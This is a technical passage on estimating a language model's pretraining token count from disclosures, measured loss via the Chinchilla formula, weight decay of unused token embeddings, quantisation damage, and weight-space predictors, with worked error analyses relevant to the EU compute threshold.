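The number of tokens may not be the main cause of the damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) measured how much a model's predictions change when its weights are slightly disturbed. This sensitivity may also matter when developers store the weights in fewer bits. The paper examined SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of training and lowered it at the end. The sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was steady and rose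 sharply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This is a correlation, and most of the paper's experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but the timing is hard to explain if the token count alone causes the damage.

Developers can also reduce the harm. Rofin and colleagues found that models forget less when fine-tuned at a lower learning rate. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when the developer moves gradually from pretraining text to fine-tuning examples, or keeps mixing in some pretraining text. Overtraining can also limit the benefit of building on an existing model. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that enlarging an overtrained model and training it further works well at first, but that a new model trained from scratch overtakes it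 given enough additional tokens.

Liquid AI's experience suggests that developers still find very long training worthwhile. In *LFM2.5-350M* (March 2026), the company describes raising the pretraining of a 350-million-parameter model from 10 to 28 trillion tokens, or from about 29,000 to 80,000 per parameter. The model's score rose from 18 to 41 per cent on an instruction-following test, but only from 19.3 to 20.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Liquid AI also added large-scale reinforcement learning, so the extra tokens may explain little of the larger gain. Neither result suggests that training on 80,000 tokens per parameter made the finished model worse.

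### How much the developer, date and model family help

An outsider can usually narrow the estimate of a model's token count by considering its developer and release date as well as its size, along with any token counts published for related models.

| What the outsider knows | Disclosed token counts | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 to 36 trillion | 36 |
| About 3 or 4 billion parameters, released in 2025 | 10 to 36 trillion | 3.6 |
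| 350 million parameters, from Liquid AI | 10 and 28 trillion | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 family, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2 and 8 trillion | 4 |
| LFM2.5 family | 19 to 38 trillion | 2 |
| Qwen3 family | 36 trillion | 1 |

A model's release date helps a great deal in estimating its token count, though there are exceptions. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion and then 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion in 2024. Yet the 1-trillion-token model in the first row dates from 2026. Its developer, DatologyAI, sells data curation and wanted to show how little training a model needs with well-chosen text. An analyst who used only the model's size and date would estimate at least ten times too many tokens, but one who knew the developer would have reason to suspect a lower count.

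A developer's past releases are a limited guide to a new model's token count, because token counts can change quickly between generations. Liquid AI increased the training data from 12 to 38 trillion tokens between two versions of its 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Three months after releasing LFM2.5-350M, which was trained on 28 trillion tokens, it released a smaller model trained on 19 trillion.

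The best clue to a model's token count is a published count for another model in the same family, but its usefulness depends on whether the developer trains every size on the same number of tokens. The Qwen3 models all share one count, so knowing it for one model is enough. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model trained on four times as many tokens as the 2-billion-parameter one.

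For a recent model from a typical developer, the plausible token counts therefore span a factor of about two to four. An analyst who guesses 19 trillion tokens, near the middle of the 2025 range, would be off by at most a factor of 1.9 for the models in that row. The true uncertainty is larger, because all these figures come from developers who chose to publish them, and those who don't may train differently.

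Whether an unknown token count matters depends on the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in pretraining, more than five times the highest count listed here, so its size is enough to rule that out in practice. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would need only 24 trillion. Its pretraining would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 15 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^25 at 36 trillion, so reasonable guesses about the token count could put it on either side of the threshold.

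## Can the model's loss be turned back into a token count?

More training lowers a model's loss, so a finished model's loss gives some indication of how long it was trained. Anyone who has the weights can measure the loss on a text of their choice. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). An analyst with a formula linking loss to parameters and training tokens can put in the measured loss and the parameter count, and solve for the tokens.

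The best-known formula of this kind comes from the Chinchilla work. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to the final losses of their training runs, as the third of their three methods:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that have to come from experiments. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

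D appears only in the data term, so solving for it is simple:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

The whole estimate depends on L − E − A/N^α, the measured loss minus the ideal loss and the size term. This difference is tiny for a model trained on a great many tokens.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in tokens

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives

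L = 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.032 = 2.022 nats

The data term is less than 2 per cent of the total. If the same model had stopped at 160 billion tokens, the amount the Chinchilla ratio gives, its loss would have been 2.157. Training on 94 times as many tokens therefore lowers the loss by only 0.13 nats.

Calculus shows how much a measurement error matters. When D grows, L falls at a rate of β × B/D^β for each unit of ln D, the natural logarithm of D. Turning this around, an error of ΔL in the loss shifts the estimate of ln D by about

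ΔL / (β × B/D^β)

At 15 trillion tokens, β times the data term is 0.0116, so an error of 0.01 nats in the measured loss shifts ln D by 0.87, which multiplies or divides the estimated token count D by about 2.4. This is a linear approximation. The exact formula gives 7 trillion tokens if the measured loss is 0.01 nats too high and 42 trillion if it is 0.01 nats too low.

| True token count | Data term (nats) | Estimate if the loss is 0.01 too high | Estimate if the loss is 0.01 too low |
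|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 0.166 | 136 billion | 190 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 0.74 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 7 trillion | 42 trillion |
| 36 trillion | 0.023 | 13 trillion | 170 trillion |

At the Chinchilla ratio, the same error changes the answer by less than 20 per cent. The method would have worked best on the models of 2022, but outsiders could often guess their token counts without it. Overtraining makes the method unreliable because the data term becomes smaller than the errors in the calculation. If the measured loss in the 15-trillion-token example is more than 0.032 nats too low, the remainder is negative and the formula has no solution.

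Keeping the error to 0.01 nats is hard, because that is only half a per cent of the loss. The scaling law that Gadre and colleagues fitted to small runs predicted the loss of a much larger one to within 0.7 per cent, which is very good for a forecast. But in the 15-trillion-token example, an error of 0.7 per cent would put the estimate anywhere from about 5 to 76 trillion tokens.

Errors of this size could put a model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. For that model, an error of 0.01 nats in either direction would lead the formula to estimate 10 or 87 trillion tokens, and compute of 4 × 10^24 or 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

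### The same loss with different constants

Published estimates of the formula's constants differ, even when they come from the same training runs. The table below shows the value of D that each set of constants gives for the losses the refitted formula predicts at 160 billion and 15 trillion tokens. The refitted constants return the original token counts by construction.

| Constants | Tokens from a loss of 2.157 nats | Tokens from a loss of 2.022 nats |
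|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 160 billion | 15 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 175 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 121 billion | 1.1 trillion |

For the heavily trained model, using the original constants reduces the estimated token count by a factor of nine or more. Near the Chinchilla ratio, all three estimates are within about 25 per cent of their median.

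Besiroglu and colleagues derived their constants while checking the original fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a figure in DeepMind's paper that plots each training run as a dot coloured by its loss. They read the position and colour of each dot from the image file and fitted the formula to 240 runs. The colour scale limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats.

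The paper rounds its printed constants, and the rounding matters most for β. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Using the rounded value makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens.

The more serious fault was in the fitting. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the error, and stops when further steps seem to reduce it very little. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the remaining improvements look negligible, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The team confirmed this explanation.

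The original confidence intervals were far too narrow, which was one sign of a problem with the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent that relates the best model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The original constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. The faulty fit also explains the ratios above 40 in Sardana and colleagues' examples.

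The refit is better, but not nearly precise enough to recover a token count. Its standard error for E is 0.03 nats, about the size of the entire data term at 15 trillion tokens. Errors in the constants partly cancel, so the formula can predict losses within the range of the original experiments more accurately than that figure suggests. But those experiments stopped at about 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 30 times that. The refitted and unrounded original formulas differ by 0.02 nats at 160 billion tokens and by 0.08 nats at 15 trillion.

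These problems don't undermine the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the original results respond to various changes and found that the rule holds up. The best division depends on how the size and data terms trade off against each other, so E drops out of the calculation. Solving for D, however, requires the absolute level of the loss, so an error in E directly affects the answer.

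The shape of the formula is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla form, which adds the effects of size and data, with an alternative that links them. On one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla form's error was more than twice the alternative's when extrapolating to higher token counts. It was about six times as large in the furthest extrapolation from a reduced set of runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects such difficulties with the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models describe the same data about equally well.

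Better fitting methods may help, but none is clearly the best yet. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared ways of choosing training runs and extrapolating from them, using 4,524 snapshots of language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Each extrapolation was to 20 times the largest compute in the fitted runs. No combination of selection and extrapolation methods did best on every benchmark, and the projections were very sensitive to design choices. An analyst applying the Chinchilla constants to Llama 3.1 8B would be extrapolating much further, because that model took about 240 times as much compute as the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments.

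### Measuring the right loss

Even perfect constants would apply only to losses measured in the same way as those in the original experiments. If some of the test text was in the training data, for example, the model may have memorised it, which would make the loss too low. If 1 per cent of the test tokens come from memorised passages with a loss near zero, the average loss falls by about 0.02 nats, and the estimate in the 15-trillion-token example rises to about 250 trillion. An outsider without the training data can't check for this overlap directly.

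Text written after the model's training ended avoids most of the problem, but it may be easier or harder to predict than the text used to fit the constants. OpenAI's published losses, measured on the company's own code, show how large such differences can be. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. This is far below the refitted E of 1.82, so the Chinchilla formula would have no solution for GPT-3.5 on this test at any model size or training length. Code is often more predictable than ordinary prose, and OpenAI also uses a different tokenizer.

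The loss depends on the tokenizer because it is an average per token. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that splits text into fewer pieces gives a higher loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well. At the characters-per-token rates Meta reports for its English sample, a loss of 2.02 nats per Llama 3 token equals about 1.63 per Llama 2 token. The difference of 0.4 nats is more than twelve times the data term. Measuring loss per character or byte makes models comparable, but the analyst then has to convert the result into loss per token for DeepMind's tokenizer. A 1 per cent mistake in that conversion adds another 0.02 nats of error.

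Post-training also changes the loss, while the formula describes a base model, which has only been pretrained. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. This is true for anyone who has the base model, but outsiders who have only the post-trained model measure a loss that later training has changed by an unknown amount. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text. If post-training had raised the loss by 0.1 nats in the 15-trillion-token example, the formula would give only about 300 billion tokens.

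For a mixture-of-experts model, even the size term is uncertain, because the Chinchilla work doesn't establish whether N should be the total or the active parameter count. For Beam, the refitted size term is 0.119 nats if N is the active count and 0.041 if it is the total. The difference is about three times the data term for Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens.

### Constants go out of date

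A scaling law describes a particular way of training. Developers have since improved their architectures, training methods and data, so a new model can reach a given loss with fewer tokens than an old scaling law predicts. Applying the old law's constants to the new model therefore overestimates its token count.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this progress in small models. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models and methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They measured performance with question-answering tests because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different datasets. For the same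 reason, a model's loss on a single text is limited evidence of how it was trained.

Much larger differences may exist between developers working at the same time. Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its training recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute, which it attributes to more efficient algorithms. An outsider who fitted constants to one developer's models and applied them to the other's would be wrong by a similar factor, even if they measured the loss perfectly. For the same reason, a low loss is poor evidence that a model had at least some minimum amount of training.

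OpenAI's data shows that the relationship between date and loss can change abruptly at a single company. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and "log-perplexity" is the loss used here.

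Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

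With fixed constants and steady growth in compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts that loss falls by less each year. If a developer triples its training compute every year and divides the increase equally between parameters and tokens, the size and data terms each shrink by 17 or 18 per cent a year, which is a smaller amount each time. The fall in loss can speed up only if compute grows faster than before, or if better data and methods change the constants.

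Loss figures alone can't show how much of an improvement came from changes in N, D or the formula's constants. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum post responding to METR, gw (2026) proposes, as a starting hypothesis, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research while also adding compute. If this is right, N, D and the constants all changed within months of one another. An outsider who fitted a formula to OpenAI's models up to 2025 and applied it to the 2026 models would then mistake the improvement from research for additional tokens.

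Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer with GPT-4o, and notes that the held-out test set is small. The tokenizer changed well before 2026, so that alone wouldn't explain a break in February of that year. The same commentary notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so anyone estimating training effort from the loss alone would see almost no change between them.

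OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see training FLOP there instead. With only dates, outsiders can't use the chart to estimate new constants, because they would need N and D for each model, and D is the number they are trying to find.

### A full loss curve and a single end point

OpenAI's chart shows one final loss for each of many models, whereas a loss curve usually follows one model through its training. Developers record the loss at every step or every few steps, and some include the curve in their technical reports. Someone with only the released weights can measure only the final loss, unless the developer also publishes earlier snapshots, as Ai2 does for OLMo 2.

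A published loss curve can make it unnecessary to estimate the token count from the loss. If the curve's horizontal axis shows tokens, the token count is the value where the curve ends. If the axis shows training steps, the analyst also needs the batch size.

The shape of a loss curve can also give evidence about how the model was trained. When a developer keeps the learning rate steady for most of a run and lowers it at the end, the loss often drops faster during that last stage, so a late bend in the curve can reveal the schedule. Repeated data may show up as a drop in training loss when the model begins another pass through the same text. Smoothing can hide these features, and a change in the mix of training text can produce similar ones.

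For one model, N is fixed, so E and the size term combine into a single constant, and the analyst could fit that constant, B and β to the model's loss curve. But the fit requires the token count at every point on the curve, including the last, which is the count the formula was supposed to provide.

Fitting a formula to losses from the middle of a run also gives biased constants. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found this problem in the work of Kaplan and colleagues, and avoided it by training each model size with several schedule lengths. Outsiders who fit a formula to published snapshots from a single run usually can't do the same.

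A curve for the main pretraining run leaves out a good deal of compute. It normally excludes abandoned runs, smaller experiments, post-training and any teacher model's compute. A developer may also remove steps lost in a crash so that the plot shows one continuous run.

### Applying the method to released models

Some of the measurement problems have practical solutions. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The test text included web pages, code and other material, all newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. Ivanov also adjusted the losses so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer. Results agreed closely across three mixtures of text, but less well across individual datasets.

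Ivanov used these losses to study capability, not to estimate token counts. At a given base-model loss, newer models scored higher on an index of benchmark results, gaining about 6.9 points a year, roughly half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. Much of the recent progress therefore doesn't appear in the base model's loss. The loss also doesn't reflect post-training compute, so even an exact solution for D would cover only pretraining.

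To turn such measurements into token counts, an analyst would need constants suited to each developer's data and methods. The natural way to estimate them is to compare models from the same family, but their token counts often vary too little. All the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the data term should be roughly the same for each, and B and β can't be estimated by comparing their losses. Liquid AI trained versions of its 350-million-parameter model on 10 and 28 trillion tokens, which is closer to what the method requires. But the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that their losses differ by only 0.011 nats, about as much as the measurement error that changed the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model from 15 trillion tokens to 7 or 42 trillion.

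## Do the weights keep a trace of how long training lasted?

A model's loss depends on its data and training methods as well as its token count, so loss alone can't determine the token count. The weights may hold more direct evidence, because every training step changes them. Researchers have found possible signs of training length in the embeddings of unused tokens, in how much the model's performance drops when its weights are stored in fewer bits, and in patterns that a program can learn from many other trained models.

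### Embeddings of unused tokens

A model's vocabulary often includes tokens that never occur in its training text, because developers tend to build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched open models for tokens with little or no training and found that they typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. In GPT-2, these tokens include fragments of usernames.

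The model uses a token's row of the input embedding only when that token appears in the text, so the loss gives the training program no reason to change the row of an unused token. Weight decay can change it anyway. This is a rule, common in training recipes, that shrinks parameters slightly at every step. In AdamW, a widely used version of the Adam algorithm, each step multiplies an unused row by

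1 − learning rate × weight decay

where the weight decay is a number such as 0.1. At a learning rate of 4 × 10^-4, the row loses 0.004 per cent of its length per step and halves about every 17,000 steps. (A row's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum:

ln(starting length / final length) ≈ weight decay × sum of the learning rates at every step

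The left side is called the log-decay. An outsider can measure the final length in the released files and make a good guess at the starting length, because developers usually start from small random numbers of a standard size.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this equation in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, a study of a fault that these tiny rows cause when someone trains a released model further. They trained small models for 3,000 steps with 500 unused tokens. All 500 rows shrank to about 41 per cent of their starting length, matching the equation to five significant digits. Without weight decay on the embeddings, the rows kept their normal size.

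They also checked a full-sized model, Ai2's OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. It has 251 embedding rows shorter than 10^-6. None of the corresponding 251 tokens appears in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data Ai2 published, and every token that does appear has a row between 0.11 and 0.60 long. The sample covers less than 0.01 per cent of the training text, so the 251 tokens could still occur in the rest.

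The row lengths are better evidence. Of the 251 rows, 250 have lengths between 3.23 × 10^-12 and 3.50 × 10^-12, a narrow spread that random starting values would produce. If the tokens had appeared at various points in training, each appearance would have lengthened the row, and the lengths would now differ widely. The remaining row is nearly 200,000 times longer, which could mean that its token appeared partway through the run.

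### From log-decay to a token count

The 250 rows have a log-decay of about 26.3, which corresponds to a starting length of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues compared this with the 26 to 27 they expected from OLMoE's training schedule. Running the calculation in the other direction gives the number of steps:

steps ≈ log-decay / (weight decay × average learning rate)

OLMoE's weight decay was 0.1. Its learning rate rose to 4 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If the curve ended at a tenth of the peak, a common choice, the average rate was about 2.2 × 10^-4, and the formula gives 1.20 million steps. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, that is 5.0 trillion tokens, 2 per cent below the true figure.

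The match is slightly less impressive than it looks. The batch size of 4.2 million tokens comes from dividing the true token count by the 1.22 million steps that Liu and colleagues report, so the comparison only tests whether the formula recovers the number of steps. The estimate also depends on the final learning rate, and would be 5.5 trillion tokens if the rate fell to zero.

Still, this calculation is far less sensitive to errors than solving for tokens from the loss. If the guessed starting length is wrong by a factor of two, the log-decay changes by 0.69, which shifts OLMoE's estimated token count by less than 3 per cent. The log-decay also keeps growing as training continues, whereas the loss changes less and less.

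But someone with only the weights doesn't know the learning rates, the weight decay or the batch size. The log-decay gives only the sum of the learning rates multiplied by the weight decay, and many different training runs share the same value. The table below shows what a log-decay of 26.3 would imply under other plausible settings. Each row after the first changes one of OLMoE's settings.

| Assumed settings | Steps | Tokens |
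|---|---|---|
| OLMoE's settings | 1.20 million | 5.0 trillion |
| Peak learning rate three times as high | 0.40 million | 1.7 trillion |
| Learning rate steady for 90% of the run, then falling to zero | 0.69 million | 2.9 trillion |
| Weight decay half as large | 2.4 million | 10 trillion |
| Batch of 16 million tokens | 1.20 million | 19 trillion |

The highest estimate is about eleven times the lowest, so an analyst who doesn't know the learning rate, weight decay and batch size would do better to guess the token count from the developer and release date. Developers who publish those settings often publish the token count too, so the calculation is more useful for checking a stated token count than for estimating an undisclosed one.

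### Where the embedding trace is missing or misleading

Many models have no such rows. Liu and colleagues searched the embeddings in 291 Hugging Face repositories for rows shorter than 10^-6 whose tokens the tokenizer can produce from ordinary text.

| Type of model | Repositories | With near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input embedding and output layer | 101 | 0 |
| Separate matrices, transformer | 152 | 47 (31%) |
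| Separate matrices, gated or hybrid | 38 | 20 (53%) |

Transformers are the standard design for language models and rely on attention. Gated models instead carry a running summary of the earlier text, and hybrids combine the two.

A shared matrix prevents the shrinkage because the output layer scores every token, and training keeps adjusting the rows of unused tokens to lower their scores. The method therefore doesn't work on many small models, which are often the most heavily overtrained. SmolLM3, Liquid AI's small LFM2.5 models and the smaller Qwen3 models all share the matrix. Llama 3.1 8B keeps the two matrices separate and has near-zero rows. Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate, but the audit found no near-zero rows of this kind in them.

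In another 25 repositories, only tokens that the tokenizer can't produce from text have near-zero rows. Some of these rows are padding, which developers add to round up the vocabulary size. They could work just as well for measuring training length, unless the developer set them to zero or added them after training.

The trace may become rarer. Ai2 already excludes embeddings from weight decay in OLMo 2, and Liu and colleagues recommend this as the default because near-zero rows can disrupt later training. A tokenizer that closely matches the training data also leaves fewer unused tokens to measure. Land and Bartolo found only 10 clearly under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its tokenizer from the model's training dataset.

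Converting OLMoE's weights to float16 would erase the trace. The individual numbers in its unused rows are around 10^-13. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can store numbers that small, but float16 rounds anything much below 10^-7 to zero.

Even where the rows survive, they mostly reflect pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune with a much lower learning rate and for far fewer steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 further steps at a peak rate of 2 × 10^-5 would add only about 0.001 to the log-decay of a token that remained unused. A fine-tuned model also inherits its base model's rows. For example, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B has near-zero rows, but most of their shrinkage presumably happened during Meta's pretraining.

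Post-training can also remove the evidence, because a row starts to grow again once its token appears. The base version of Moonshot's Kimi Linear has near-zero rows for the markers that separate turns in a chat. The audit lists no such rows in the chat version, probably because Moonshot used those markers in post-training.

A developer could also change the rows deliberately. Multiplying OLMoE's 250 rows by a million would lower their log-decay by 13.8 and cut the estimated token count from 5.0 to 2.4 trillion. Users probably wouldn't notice, since the tokens hardly ever occur and the rows would still be tiny. The change would preserve the narrow relative spread of the rows' lengths, so the edited rows would look like those from a genuine, shorter run.

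### Damage from storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, it rounds each weight to one of the 16 values available in its group. This rounding usually raises the loss, and some researchers have found that it does so more in models that trained for longer.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, measured this increase in more than 1,500 quantised snapshots. Their main experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots from throughout training. They took six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at points up to 206 billion tokens, and converted the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They then fitted the formula

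increase in loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

where P is the number of bits per weight and N leaves out the embeddings. The damage grows with training and shrinks with model size and precision.

This looks like a promising way to estimate the token count. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts that quantizing to 4 bits raises the loss by 0.04 nats after 160 billion training tokens and by 0.40 after 15 trillion. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that the ordinary loss changes by only 0.13 nats over the same range. The estimate of D is also less sensitive to error, since a 10 per cent error in the measured damage changes it by only about 20 per cent.

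Measuring damage also avoids some of the problems with measuring loss. The analyst compares two versions of one model on the same text, so the difficulty of the text partly cancels out. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ouyang and colleagues got almost identical results on web pages and on Wikipedia articles.

They propose using the damage from quantisation to measure a model's "training level", meaning how fully it has been trained for its size. If quantisation does almost no harm, they argue, the model probably hasn't yet used the full precision of its weights. They predict that a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion training tokens before 4-bit quantisation raised its loss by 0.2 nats, and that a 405-billion-parameter model would need nearly 50 trillion.

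These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, because 17 trillion tokens is more than 80 times the longest Pythia run in the study. The published figures are also inconsistent. Solving the printed formula gives about 10 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 22 trillion for the 405-billion-parameter one, so the predictions must come from a somewhat different fit.

Ouyang and colleagues' explanation also points to the learning rate as another possible cause. They found that weights change a lot between early snapshots and very little between late ones. They suggest that an early model can tolerate changes to its weights, while rounding a late model pushes the weights outside the narrow range in which they have recently moved. But the learning rate helps determine how far weights move at each step, and in Pythia it falls during training, so later snapshots differ from earlier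 ones in both token count and learning rate.

### Is the learning rate responsible?

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, set out to separate the two. They quantised hundreds of snapshots from six open training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 was especially informative because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from 4-bit quantisation rose early in training, stayed roughly level, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues saw the same timing when they disturbed SmolLM3's weights in other ways.

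An analyst using Ouyang and colleagues' formula would mistake that late increase for a lot of extra training. If the damage doubled during the final stage, the estimated token count would rise 3.7-fold, although the true count rose by only about a tenth.

OLMo 2's learning rate first fell slowly along a cosine curve and then quickly in a short final stage. The damage from 3-bit quantisation grew gradually during the slow fall and steeply during the fast one.

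These comparisons use other developers' training runs, which differ in many ways. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model at a steady learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. They copied the model at points from 12 to 82 billion tokens and trained each copy further while lowering the learning rate, as is done at the end of a training run. After this final stage, quantisation damaged all the copies about equally, whatever their token count. Ouyang and colleagues' formula predicts about three times as much damage after 100 billion tokens as after 12 billion.

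The experiments don't rule out an effect of token count. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used cosine schedules instead, the damage varied with the length of the run. In a smaller model with 70 million parameters, it also grew somewhat with the token count under the steady schedule, though more slowly than under the cosine one. Their own models were very small, and the longest of these runs used less than 1 per cent of the tokens in a typical modern run. But the SmolLM3 result, which the formula can't easily account for, comes from a full-sized model trained on trillions of tokens.

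Several other choices also affect how much damage quantisation does. A higher peak learning rate reduced the damage, even when models had similar losses before quantisation. Stronger weight decay also reduced it, but by less. Averaging the weights of several models helped too, and the merged OLMo 2 models were less sensitive to quantisation than any of the models that went into them.

Post-training makes the released model even harder to interpret. In SmolLM3, training on longer contexts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantisation. A later stage meant to teach reasoning greatly increased it, and two further stages of fine-tuning reduced it again. The published model averages weights from two of these stages. An outsider measuring that model cannot tell how much of the damage comes from the number of pretraining tokens.

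### Predictors trained on other models' weights

Researchers can train many models under known conditions and have a program learn which features of the weights go with which conditions, instead of deriving a formula. This approach is part of a field called weight-space learning.

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* to estimate the number of images used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a pair of small matrices for each layer it adapts. The product of the two matrices is the change that fine-tuning makes to that layer.

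This change tends to be larger when there are fewer training images, which Salama and colleagues attribute to faster overfitting. Their method, DSiRe, represents each layer's matrices by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. For each layer of a new model, it finds the most similar layer among models whose number of training images is known. Its estimate is the most common number among these matches.

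In most tests, the known examples were 75 or 90 models fine-tuned on 15 collections of images. Salama and colleagues tested DSiRe on models fine-tuned on 35 other collections.

| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 41.77 images |

The method chooses from a short list that includes the right answer, which is much easier than estimating an unknown number. Accuracy is highest in the last row partly because the options there are far apart.

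DSiRe also recovers the number of unique images in the fine-tuning set, which is not enough to calculate compute. In the main tests, the fine-tuning recipe used the same number of steps whatever the number of images, so a model with 10 images saw each of them more often than a model with 50, and the two could have almost the same training compute. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the number of unique tokens, while training compute depends on the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

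The predictor works best on models trained in the same way as its examples. When Salama and colleagues applied mirroring to every training image, a common way to add variety to a small dataset, accuracy for the 1-to-50 range fell from 86 to 60 per cent. A different batch size lowered it to about 82 per cent. They leave estimating the size of pretraining datasets to future work, which would have to handle far more data and much larger matrices.

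Other researchers have tried to predict how far through training a model is. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) trained a network to compress the weights of other networks into short descriptions, then tested whether a model's accuracy, settings and training epoch could be predicted from them. The descriptions did contain information about the state of training. The networks he studied were mostly small image classifiers, which take so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them and save each one at many points during training.

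Larger networks are harder to compare directly. Reordering the neurons within a layer, with matching changes to the next layer, does not affect what the network does, so two sets of weights can look quite different and still describe the same model. A predictor has to ignore such differences, either through its design or by learning from enough examples.

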